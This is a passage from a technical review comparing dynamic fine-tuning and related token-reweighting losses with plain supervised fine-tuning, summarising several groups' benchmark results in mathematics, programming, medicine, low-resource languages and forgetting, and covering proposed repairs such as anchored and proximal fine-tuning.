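Three other groups have trained some of these models on NuminaMath and used the same five tests. Li and colleagues used the equivalent loss 1 − p on 67,000 solutions. Wang and colleagues kept the original design. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

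| Lead over plain SFT (points) | Wu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.69 | 4.07 | – | – |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 8.33 | 8.01 | 7.75 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 13.57 | 15.75 | 13.57 | 17.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.53 | 13.84 | 12.35 | 15.59 |

The results vary little between training runs, so this variation cannot explain DFT's lead over SFT. When Wang and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B comparison with three random seeds, SFT averaged 23.28% and DFT 36.31%, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.40 points.

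The pattern is much the same with LoRA. In Wu's LoRA runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.87% with SFT and 32.90% with DFT, and LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 2.56% with SFT and 4.63% with DFT.

A badly chosen learning rate for SFT does not explain DFT's gains either. Wu's group tried four learning rates on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and both SFT and DFT did best at 0.0001 and 0.00005. Batch sizes from 32 to 256 made little difference. To test whether DFT benefits simply from having a smaller loss, Wang and colleagues rescaled its token weights to average 1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT scored 35.89% originally, 35.77% with rescaling over each batch, and 37.45% with rescaling over each answer.

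None of these checks varied the number of passes through the data, which made a large difference to SFT in the study by Ren and colleagues. The reruns also used the original dataset and tests, so they show that the result is repeatable, but not how much it depends on the experimental design.

### When SFT harms the model

DFT can score higher than SFT either because DFT improves the model or because SFT makes it worse, and both happened in these experiments. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wu and colleagues found that SFT lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 6.68% to 2.48% and on AMC 2023 from 27.96% to 26.09%, although they describe the AMC change in the text as an improvement of 1.86 points. SFT also lowered the average accuracy of some other models.

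| Model | Untrained | Plain SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.50 | 9.08 | 18.96 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, with LoRA | 22.01 | 20.00 | 34.66 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.87 | 23.22 | 36.36 |

The Qwen3-4B-Base scores come from Li, He and colleagues, and the others from Wang and colleagues. SFT did the clearest damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. SFT on NuminaMath halved the model's accuracy, while DFT raised it by less than half a point, so DFT's lead of nearly ten points over SFT came almost entirely from avoiding that damage. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT led SFT by 13 points, about half because SFT lowered accuracy and half because DFT raised it.

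DFT substantially improved both Qwen3 models, which are newer than those in the original experiment. Its advantage is therefore not limited to Qwen2.5-Math, although all the newer models come from the Qwen family.

Gains over the untrained model are harder to determine than gains over SFT because research groups report different starting scores. For the untrained DeepSeekMath-7B, Wu and colleagues report 2.64%, while Wang and colleagues report 16.17%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three groups report between 20% and 21.3%, while Li, He and colleagues report 10.03%. Differences this large for the same model on the same problems almost certainly come from the prompt or from how the scoring program extracts the answer. An untrained model may be able to solve a problem but not present the result in a format the program can read.

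Comparing DFT with SFT is more reliable than comparing it with the model before fine-tuning, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. SFT raised DeepSeekMath-7B's score by 7.2 points in Wu's experiment and lowered it by 3.4 points in Wang's, but DFT scored about eight points higher than SFT in both.

Average accuracy can rise without the model being able to solve more problems. Wang and colleagues report pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, for seven models trained on NuminaMath. On six of the seven, both SFT and DFT left pass@16 lower than it was before fine-tuning. DFT had a higher pass@16 than SFT on five models. Its small deficit on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, described in the previous section, almost vanished when averaged over three seeds (55.29% for SFT and 55.02% for DFT). The drop in pass@16 therefore comes mainly from training on this dataset, whichever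 loss function is used.

### Better training solutions

The choice of training data can matter more than the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 20.95% before training, on two other datasets, GSM8K and ScaleQuest-Math. GSM8K is an older collection of grade-school word problems. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an earlier model from the same family, wrote the solutions in ScaleQuest-Math, so their style is probably closer to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own.

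| Training data | Examples | Plain SFT | DFT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,400 | 9.50 | 15.66 | 6.16 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 23.54 | 35.89 | 12.35 |
| ScaleQuest-Math | 100,000 | 40.08 | 43.60 | 3.52 |

Plain SFT on ScaleQuest-Math beat DFT on NuminaMath by more than four points. Compared with plain SFT on NuminaMath, changing the dataset added 16.5 points, changing the loss added 12.4, and changing both added 20.1. On GSM8K, both SFT and DFT lowered the model's score, though DFT again lowered it less.

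Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison with OpenR1-Math, whose solutions come from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. They used about 45,000 problems after filtering out wrong solutions and those longer than 8,192 tokens, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for three passes. SFT scored 29.16% and DFT 38.19%. DFT's nine-point lead is smaller than its 13.6-point lead on NuminaMath, but still large.

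*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* reports a larger lead of 19.3 points for the same model and dataset, mainly because its baseline is weaker. Plain SFT scored about 19.7% in that study and 29.2% in the other, while the scores for probability weighting were within a point of each other. The size of DFT's advantage on good data therefore depends heavily on how well researchers train the baseline.

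The limit on answer length makes the OpenR1-Math result harder to interpret. A limit of 4,096 tokens is generous for a model that imitates NuminaMath's short solutions, but a model that imitates solutions of up to 8,192 tokens may reach the limit before it gets to a result, and its answer then counts as wrong. Wu and colleagues state that the other training details stayed the same. If that includes the limit of 2,048 tokens per training example, the models were not trained on the end of many solutions.

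The scores in these experiments are also far below the best that plain SFT can achieve. The highest MATH500 score the four groups report for DFT on NuminaMath is 69.0%, on Qwen3-8B-Base. Plain SFT reached 85.0% in the study by Huan and colleagues and 94.4% in Qin and Springenberg's baseline. Those models were larger and learned from better solutions, so the gap is not evidence against DFT. But a gain from 24% to 37% on NuminaMath is weak evidence about what DFT would add to a strong SFT recipe.

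### Small tests and low scores

In Wu's experiment, the DFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.1 points higher on AIME 2024 than the SFT version, which is fewer than two extra problems solved per attempt at the exam. It scored 1.9 points higher than the model before fine-tuning, or nine more right answers out of 480. In Wang's experiment, the model's score fell from 8.74% before fine-tuning to 7.93% after DFT.

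Wang's DFT model scored 7.93% on 30 AIME problems, averaged over 16 answers to each, and solved only four of the problems in any of its attempts. If we treat the 30 as a sample of the problems an AIME might contain, the standard error of that score is at least 3.7 points. More answers per problem would not bring it below that, because there would still be only 30 problems.

Scores on MATH500 vary much less. The four groups' DFT-style versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 68.2% and 69.0% on MATH500, but between 40.9% and 48.3% on AMC 2023, a spread of about three problems. Because the five-test average weights all the tests equally, these small tests can easily decide a close comparison, such as the one between DFT and iw-SFT. They cannot explain DFT's lead over SFT on the Qwen2.5-Math models, because DFT also led by 14 to 21 points on MATH500 in Wu's experiment.

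The LLaMA results are less informative because neither SFT nor DFT produced a useful mathematical model. After DFT, LLaMA-3.2-3B got fewer than one answer in 20 right on average. Its AIME score of 0.83% is four correct answers out of 480, compared with none after SFT. Nearly 60% of DFT's 1.4-point average lead over SFT comes from MATH500.

### Does a larger model gain more?

Comparing models from different families in the main table doesn't show whether DFT's gains grow with model size. At seven or eight billion parameters, DFT's lead was 4.7 points on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 8.3 on DeepSeekMath-7B and 13.5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its largest lead was on the smallest model in the table, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The models also differ in how much mathematics their pretraining data contained and in how well they handle the test format, and either difference could outweigh the effect of size.

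The two LLaMA models are a closer match, and their results show the lead rising from 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.7 at 8 billion. But the models come from different releases and were trained with different learning rates, and the smaller one solved so few problems that a large lead was hardly possible.

The two Qwen2.5-Math models are a better test of the effect of size, because they share a family, training data and learning rate. All four groups found a smaller lead at seven billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, although the two leads differed by only 0.04 points in Wu's experiment. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* reports the same pattern on NuminaMath.

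Wang and colleagues also trained two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, so readers can compare the effect of model size with that of specialised pretraining.

| Model | Untrained | Plain SFT | DFT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 | 8.77 | 18.48 | 9.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.47 | 22.44 | 32.54 | 10.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.10 | 17.84 | 31.41 | 13.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.95 | 23.54 | 35.89 | 12.35 |

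DFT's lead over SFT on general-purpose models was 0.4 points larger at 14 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, a difference within the variation between random seeds. At 1.5 billion parameters, specialised pretraining in mathematics increased the lead by almost four points. The relative gain shrank with model size, since DFT more than doubled the SFT score of Qwen2.5-1.5B but raised that of Qwen2.5-14B by only 45%.

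iw-SFT shows a different pattern in Wu's experiment. Its lead over plain SFT rose from 12.3 to 16.0 points between the two Qwen2.5-Math models, and from −1.0 to 0.5 between the two LLaMA models. These are single runs with the separate settings described above, and AIME and AMC contribute much of the growth on Qwen2.5-Math. Qin and Springenberg's 32-billion-parameter result cannot extend the trend, because it used different data and much longer answers.

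The main evidence that the gains grow with model size comes from Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics. They report that the gap between 1 − p and NLL widens steadily with size, but they plot the scores without listing them. Their largest model is much larger than Wang's, so both results could be right if most of the growth occurs above 14 billion parameters, but the results are hard to reconcile below that size.

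Li and colleagues found a clearer effect of size in general instruction following. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the same mixture of instructions and compared the NLL and 1 − p losses on AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model picks the better of two answers. The smallest model did better with NLL, while the largest did better with 1 − p.

They attribute both trends to the strength of the model's existing knowledge. A larger model usually gives the demonstrated tokens higher probabilities, so a loss that gives little weight to unlikely tokens discards less of the useful information. This could also explain why the lead did not grow between the two Qwen2.5-Math models. Before training, the two models gave the tokens of the maths solutions almost the same mean probability, 0.80 and 0.81, so the larger one had hardly any advantage by this measure.

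But neither mean probability nor parameter count predicts how much a particular model will gain. Mean probability was nearly the same for all four models that Li and colleagues trained on NuminaMath, yet 1 − p beat NLL by 4 to 16 points, depending on the model. Mean probability may still help identify tasks on which DFT is worth trying.

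## Do the gains carry over to other tasks, and where do they reverse?

DFT also beats plain SFT in programming and in mathematics with diagrams, at least on models that are already good at the task. It does worse than plain SFT when the demonstrations contain facts, symbols or languages that the model hardly knows, and can even leave the model worse than before training. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the base model predicts the training tokens. Their explanation fits tasks where the base model predicts these tokens very well or very badly. It fits medical questions less well, because the outcome there also depends on the amount of data.

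### Programming and visual mathematics

Wu and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems graded by automatic tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model pretrained heavily on code, scored 62.2% before fine-tuning, 67.7% after DFT and 54.9% after SFT. DFT's lead over SFT is 21 problems, 12 of which come from SFT lowering the model's original score.

The damage is less surprising given that the training data was not a coding dataset. Wu's group trained on the best-rated answer to each of 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general dataset. Li and colleagues trained the same model on 75,000 coding examples, using the equivalent loss 1 − p.

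| HumanEval (% solved) | Training data | Untrained | Plain SFT | DFT or 1 − p | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | General answers | 43.3 | 41.5 | 45.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | General answers | 52.4 | 51.8 | 56.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | General answers | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding examples | 61.6 | 80.4 | 83.5 | 3.1 |

With suitable data, plain SFT improved the model by almost 19 points, and the advantage of the 1 − p loss shrank to five problems. Plain SFT trained on coding examples also beat DFT trained on general answers by nearly 13 points, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss, as it did in mathematics. The 1 − p loss still scored slightly higher on three related tests, averaging 77.8% across all four, compared with 74.7% for NLL.

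Wu's group also tested the models on MultiPL-E, a set of programming tasks in several languages. DFT's average over eight languages was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than SFT's, depending on the model. SFT scored higher in seven of the 24 comparisons by language and model, including JavaScript on all three models.

The same researchers tested visual mathematics by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, on the visual reasoning dataset WeThink. DFT beat SFT by 37.5% to 35.7% on MathVerse, 22.3% to 21.0% on MathVision and 23.7% to 23.3% on WeMath. Both losses raised the WeMath score by more than 19 points from 4.1% before training, probably because the model learned to give its answers in the expected form. The experiment is weak evidence that DFT helps with images, because it used one small model and DFT led by less than two points on each benchmark.

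### Facts, letter art and low-resource languages

DFT lowered accuracy on factual questions. Wu and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries with answers in Wikipedia. The model, which they do not name, scored 31.24% before fine-tuning, 36.62% after SFT and 30.14% after DFT. Their explanation is that DFT takes its weights from the model's own confidence, so it reinforces predictions that were already likely.

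Suppose two questions have one-token answers, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Under NLL, the gradients on the right answers' logits have sizes 0.30 and 0.90, so the harder question gets three times as much training signal as the easier one. Under DFT, the sizes are 0.21 and 0.09, so the harder question gets less than half as much.

DFT can make a model worse at programming too. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested LLaMA-2-7B, an older model that solved only 17.1% of HumanEval before training. The researchers trained it on 10,000 coding examples for two passes, then averaged its scores on HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both. The average rose from 20.3% to 26.4% with SFT and to 25.7% with iw-SFT, but fell to 19.8% with DFT. iw-SFT may have avoided the drop because its weight depends on how much an answer's probability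 has grown, not on how large it is.

The most extreme reversal comes from letter-art puzzles, in which the model has to read a word drawn with keyboard characters. Li and colleagues generated 40,000 puzzles for training and 20,000 for testing. None of their four models could solve any before training, and all four still solved none after training with 1 − p. After training with NLL, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.20%, but the other three solved only 0.6% to 1.3%, so only one model showed a large gap.

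The result is less dramatic but broader for low-resource languages, which have little training text. Li's group trained two models on 95,000 instructions in Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in each language.

| Average over seven languages (%) | Untrained | NLL | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |

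NLL did better in all 14 comparisons, although 1 − p still improved both averages. The questions derive from MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores about 10%. The untrained models scored below that and the trained ones not far above it, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to give a readable answer.

### The model-capability continuum

Li's group arranges these results along a "model-capability continuum". A model-task pair is model-strong if pretraining has already taught the model most of what the demonstrations contain, and model-weak if it has taught the model almost nothing relevant. They expect 1 − p to work better at the strong end, NLL to work better at the weak end, and the two to differ little in the middle. The gradient-flow theorem implies the same pattern under idealised assumptions.

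Their measure is the mean probability that the base model assigns to the demonstrated tokens in the training set. A developer can compute it before training by running the model over the data once.

| Training data | Mean token probability | Better loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 0.76 to 0.81 | 1 − p, by 4 to 16 points |
| Medical reasoning | 0.50 to 0.59 | Neither consistently |
| Letter-art puzzles | 0.01 (0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B) | NLL, by up to 35 points |

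At the bottom of this scale, a model trained with 1 − p hardly learns because unlikely tokens get very small gradients. A token at p = 0.01, like "Whence" in the earlier example, gets only a hundredth of the gradient it would get under NLL. Such a small gradient raises p slowly, and the gradient can't become large until p has grown.

To see how long the delay lasts, take one demonstrated token whose competitors are numerous and individually very unlikely. Suppose training follows the gradient of the logits in infinitely small steps. The token's probability then grows at these rates:

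NLL: dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

1 − p: dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Integrating them gives the time, in arbitrary units, each loss takes to raise p to 0.9. The three starting points roughly match the three kinds of data above.

| Probability at the start | Time with NLL | Time with 1 − p | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 121.5 | 7.7 |

When a token's probability starts at 0.8 or 0.5, the two losses take similar times to raise it to 0.9. When it starts at 0.01, the loss 1 − p takes 51 units of time to raise it to 0.02, more than three times as long as NLL takes to raise it to 0.9. When NLL reaches 0.9, the loss 1 − p has only raised the probability from 0.010 to 0.012.

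Two of Li and colleagues' measurements agree with this calculation. On the puzzles, training with NLL gave the training tokens a higher mean probability than training with 1 − p, the reverse of the result in mathematics. So 1 − p failed even to fit the examples. They also varied α in the family of losses (1 − p^α)/α. Puzzle performance was best at α = 0.1, the lowest value they tried, and deteriorated quickly as α approached 1. At α = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps 63% of the pull it has under NLL.

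But slow learning cannot be the whole explanation, because training with 1 − p lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for how closely its answers resembled the right word. On a scale from 0 to 100, Li's group measured 44.9 before training, 82.5 after NLL and 10.15 after 1 − p. The AdamW optimiser may be responsible. It enlarges small gradients, and under 1 − p most of the gradient comes from the few tokens the model can already predict, so training may have pushed the model hard towards those tokens. LLaMA-3.1-8B also scored exactly 10.15 after 1 − p, which suggests that both models ended up giving the same answer to every puzzle.

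### How far to trust the gauge

Li's group reports mean token probabilities only for mathematics, medicine and the puzzles. They class programming as model-strong because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is known to have learned a lot of code. They class the seven languages as model-weak because the models had seen little of them and started with very low scores, and they then treat NLL's lead in those languages as confirming that label. A stricter test would measure the probabilities first and use them to predict the winner. Mean token probabilities are also missing for LLaMA-2-7B on code and for the Natural Questions experiment, so both reversals fit the continuum only loosely.

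A model can score high on this gauge and still perform the task badly. LLaMA-3.1-8B got about 1% of the mathematics problems right before training, yet it predicted the tokens of the worked solutions well, and training with 1 − p helped it. A high mean can also hide poor predictions on the tokens that matter most. If a model predicts 95 tokens of a solution with near certainty and finds the other five very unlikely, the mean is about 0.95, even if those five tokens contain the only step it needs to learn. Li and colleagues warn that predicted probability can be misleading when a model is confidently wrong.

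A comparison on general instruction following comes close to keeping the task fixed and varying only the model. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, the model trained with 1 − p beat the one trained with NLL in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. This is the trend the continuum predicts, but size was not the only difference between the runs. The learning rate also fell, from 0.00005 for the smallest model to 0.000002 and 0.000001 for the other two.

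### Medical questions as a test

Medicine is in the middle of the continuum, where the choice of loss should make little difference. Li and colleagues trained four models on 23,000 worked medical questions and tested them on ten question sets. The averages below are unweighted means of the ten scores and are slightly higher than the averages printed in the paper.

| Model | Mean token probability | Untrained | NLL | 1 − p | Lead of 1 − p |
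|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 19.7 | 40.1 | 37.8 | −2.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 22.7 | 50.5 | 49.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 19.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 28.6 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 0.3 |

The two losses have similar average scores, as predicted, and NLL scores higher on the two models with the lower token probabilities. With only four models and such small differences, that pattern could be chance. Differences on individual benchmarks are larger and go in both directions. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the loss 1 − p scored almost 13 points higher than NLL on the medical part of GPQA, a very small set, and 10 points lower on one version of MedBullets.

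*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a much larger gap between the methods. Its training set was MedMCQA, medical exam questions with responses that explain the subject and end with the letter of the correct option. The scores are averages over three multiple-choice tests for LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 31.38% before training.

| Training examples | Plain SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
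| 30,000 | 36.02 | 33.14 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 38.06 |

DFT left the model worse than before when trained on 10,000 examples, but beat SFT by more than two points with 100,000. The longer training may explain this, because tokens that start with a low probability need many steps to gain weight under DFT. Three passes in batches of 64 take about 470 steps for the smallest set and 4,700 for the largest. In mathematics, where DFT works quickly, more data brought no such improvement. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.8% after DFT on 10,000 NuminaMath solutions and 26.0% after DFT on 100,000.

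*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a controlled study with synthetic data, found that DFT was less sensitive than SFT to the difficulty of the training data and could beat SFT when the examples were too hard for the size of the dataset. The medical results do not match this, since DFT did worst on the medical questions with the smallest dataset. The study also found that DFT had a limited capacity to fit very complex data, which agrees better with the failures on facts and puzzles.

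The medical scores are uncertain. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports an average of 29.19% for DFT in two tables and 25.97% in two others, for what appears to be the same setting (LLaMA-2-7B with 10,000 examples). The scores on all three tests differ, so the cause is not an averaging error. Both averages are below the untrained model's, so the conclusion about DFT holds. The discrepancy matters more for iw-SFT, which averages 36.34% in one table and 33.04% in two others. SFT scores about 33.4%, so iw-SFT is either three points better or slightly worse, depending on the table.

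The paper also reports DFT on larger models, again with 10,000 medical examples.

| Model | Untrained | Plain SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 53.30 | 41.56 | 42.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.27 | 60.02 | 45.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.50 | 68.14 | 55.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.92 | 33.84 | 71.58 |

DFT lowered the average of all five models. The biggest loss, nearly 20 points, was on Qwen2.5-7B, which already answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DFT suits models with strong prior knowledge. The explanations in MedMCQA may still have been hard for the model to predict word for word, but the paper does not report the token probabilities needed to check this.

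Plain SFT also lowered three of the five averages. Its sharp drop on the 72-billion-parameter model looks like a failed run, because the same data improved that model by more than five points when the researchers used their own method. The gain on the 32-billion-parameter model is not clear evidence of new medical knowledge either. Before training, that model scored almost nine points below the 7-billion-parameter one, probably because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

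### Abilities outside the training data

Most experiments so far test a model on the subject it was trained on. Very few measure how DFT or iw-SFT affects the model's other abilities, even though the original complaint about SFT was that it generalises poorly beyond the training data.

The best evidence for DFT is the programming experiment by Wu and colleagues, because the training set, UltraFeedback, was a general one. All three models scored lower on HumanEval after SFT and higher after DFT. UltraFeedback may include some programming prompts, though, so the experiment is only partly a test of transfer. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge exam, as an out-of-domain test, but it changes the question set more than the subject. The gain of seven questions that iw-SFT made on GPQA Diamond, described earlier, is too small to be conclusive.

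Zhu and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long mathematics solutions from OpenR1-Math, then tested it on instruction following (IFEval) and on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25 | 8.75 | 66.10 | 73.94 |
| Plain SFT | 22.08 | 23.02 | 63.14 | 54.42 |
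| Plain SFT, a quarter of the learning rate | 21.25 | 22.50 | 66.54 | 68.87 |
| DFT | 10.73 | 10.10 | 54.53 | 47.34 |
| iw-SFT | 17.64 | 20.31 | 63.67 | 43.92 |

DFT lost about 27 points on IFEval and 12 on TruthfulQA, more than plain SFT on both, and gained almost nothing in mathematics. iw-SFT kept most of the improvement in mathematics but had the lowest IFEval score of all. Lowering the learning rate of plain SFT preserved far more of the model's original performance than either reweighting method did, and reduced the score on each AIME exam by less than a point. Zhu's group does not list the learning rates for DFT and iw-SFT, so better settings might have helped those methods too.

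DFT's failure in mathematics here conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that DFT beat SFT by nine points when trained on solutions from the same collection. They used a specialised mathematics model without instruction tuning and allowed much shorter answers in the tests. The style of the solutions may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues found that the tokens training pushed most strongly towards higher probability included "wait" and "alternatively", which introduce a check or a change of approach in a long solution. A model that usually gives short, direct answers probably assigns these words a low probability, so DFT would give them very little weight and the model would not learn to reason at length.

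These results also give a one-sided picture of forgetting. Zhu's group tested plain SFT on seven question sets outside mathematics, but the paper reports DFT and iw-SFT results for only IFEval and TruthfulQA, the two on which plain SFT's score fell. Its score rose on the other five, and its average over all seven fell by only two points. Some of the IFEval loss may also come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, because a model that has learned to think at length can reach the limit before it finishes.

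Forgetting can be far worse in other settings. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that plain SFT lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. One of its tests, MathIF, requires a model to solve a mathematics problem while obeying an extra instruction, such as writing only in lowercase. MathIF would be a useful test for DFT because a model fails if it has lost either ability, and DFT's separate scores for mathematics and instruction following can hide such failures.

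DFT does not necessarily cause less forgetting than plain SFT, even though it ignores the tokens that conflict most with the model's existing predictions. It keeps raising the probability of the tokens it favours, which can change the model's other predictions, and on medical data it moved the model far from its starting point. In Zhu's tests, DFT was worse than plain SFT both at learning unlikely tokens and at preserving earlier abilities. *InfoSFT* (2026) argues that neither equal weights nor weights proportional to probability strike the right balance between these two goals.

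## Which repairs have been proposed?

Researchers trying to improve DFT disagree about what is wrong with it. Some blame the model's drift from its starting point, some blame the feedback between training and the weights, and others blame the rule that treats all unlikely tokens alike. A paper from September 2026 argues that positive weights can only shrink a harmful update, not reverse it. The new methods typically beat DFT in mathematics by two to six points when tested by the researchers who proposed them. The few tests by other groups are less favourable.

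### Holding the model near its starting point

Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) adds a KL anchor to the DFT loss:

L = L_DFT + λ · average of KL(π_base ‖ π), over positions in the demonstrations

Here π_base is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the copy. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* sets λ to 0.05 in its main experiments. The anchor's pull on each token's logit is λ times the difference between the token's original and current probabilities. It therefore has no effect on the first step and grows stronger as the model drifts.

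In the earlier example, 60% of the demonstrations continue with "so" and 40% with "hence", and the model starts at 50–50. DFT pushes the model towards always writing "so". With the anchor, the probability of "so" settles at 0.89 when λ = 0.05 and at 0.81 when λ = 0.1.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. The forward form, KL(π_base ‖ π), becomes very large when the model assigns almost no probability to a token that the base model considered plausible. The reverse form, KL(π ‖ π_base), weights tokens by their current probability, so those that have become very unlikely contribute little. In the example, a reverse anchor with λ = 0.05 would let the probability of "so" rise to 0.98. The forward form also worked better in the paper's medical tests, with the best results near λ = 0.1.

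The medical results are the strongest evidence for ASFT. After training on 10,000 exam questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 42.03% with ASFT, compared with 33.37% with plain SFT and 29.19% with DFT. The paper reports that ASFT beat SFT, DFT and the untrained model on all five models tested with this data, up to Qwen2.5-72B. On LLaMA-2-7B, ASFT's lead over DFT shrank from 12.8 points at 10,000 questions to 1.9 at 100,000, because DFT improved and ASFT got slightly worse.

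It is unclear why the anchor helps so much, but the benefit probably comes from limiting the damage that DFT does to the model's other predictions. DFT almost removes the training signal from unlikely tokens, and the anchor does not restore it. Adding a KL penalty to plain SFT lowered the medical average to 30.95%, so DFT and the penalty each did harm alone and helped only in combination.

The paper also tried an anchor that takes less compute, adding a small multiple α of the plain SFT loss, which gives each token a weight of p + α. With α = 0.05, "whence", at p = 0.01, has a weight of 0.06, much like the minimum weights Pang and He used in GOLD. Medical averages were between 34% and 37% across the values of α tested, above both SFT and DFT but well below the KL anchor.

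The evidence for ASFT is weaker in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions, the paper reports average scores of 30.50% with ASFT and 26.04% with DFT. However, DFT's five scores in the same table average 26.84%, so ASFT's lead is 3.7 points. Over half of that lead comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. ASFT led by 1.4 points with 10,000 solutions, and DFT was slightly ahead with 30,000.

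Wang and colleagues tested ASFT independently and confirmed only its medical gain. On medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 42.40% with ASFT, 33.52% with SFT and 31.59% with DFT after one pass through 100,000 training questions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about the same with ASFT (35.97%) and DFT (36.31%) over three seeds, while ASFT trailed DFT by 3.6 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The anchor did preserve coverage, as the 7B math model's pass@16 was 62.23% with ASFT and 55.02% with DFT.

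### Limiting each step

Proximal supervised fine-tuning (PSFT), from Zhu and colleagues, restrains drift by adapting the clipped ratio from PPO. For each demonstrated token, r is its current probability divided by its probability under a recent copy of the model. Training maximises the average of:

min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), with ε = 0.28

Because every demonstrated token counts as good, only the upper limit has any effect. While r is below 1.28, the gradient is r · ∇log p, which equals the plain SFT gradient when r = 1. Once r exceeds 1.28, the token contributes no gradient until the program refreshes the copy.

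| Demonstrated token | p in the recent copy | Initial pull on its logit | Pull stops when p passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whence | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0128 |
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.10 | never |

PSFT gives "Whence" its full SFT gradient, a hundred times what DFT would give it, but only until the token's probability has risen to a limit. If each refresh let that probability rise by 28%, it would need about 16 refreshes to reach 0.5. Tokens that already have a probability above 0.78 can never reach the limit. PSFT therefore slows the learning of unlikely tokens without shrinking their gradients almost to zero, the way DFT does. It also differs from iw-SFT, which gives more weight to answers that have become more likely.

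Zhu's group trained two instruction-tuned models on long mathematics solutions and compared PSFT with plain SFT, with and without a KL penalty.

| Average score (%) | Untrained | Plain SFT | SFT with KL penalty | PSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, six maths tests | 37.98 | 47.99 | 47.08 | 46.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seven other tests | 59.85 | 57.90 | 57.38 | 61.26 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, six maths tests | 20.11 | 36.80 | 34.51 | 35.93 |
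| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, seven other tests | 52.70 | 50.49 | 49.31 | 59.25 |

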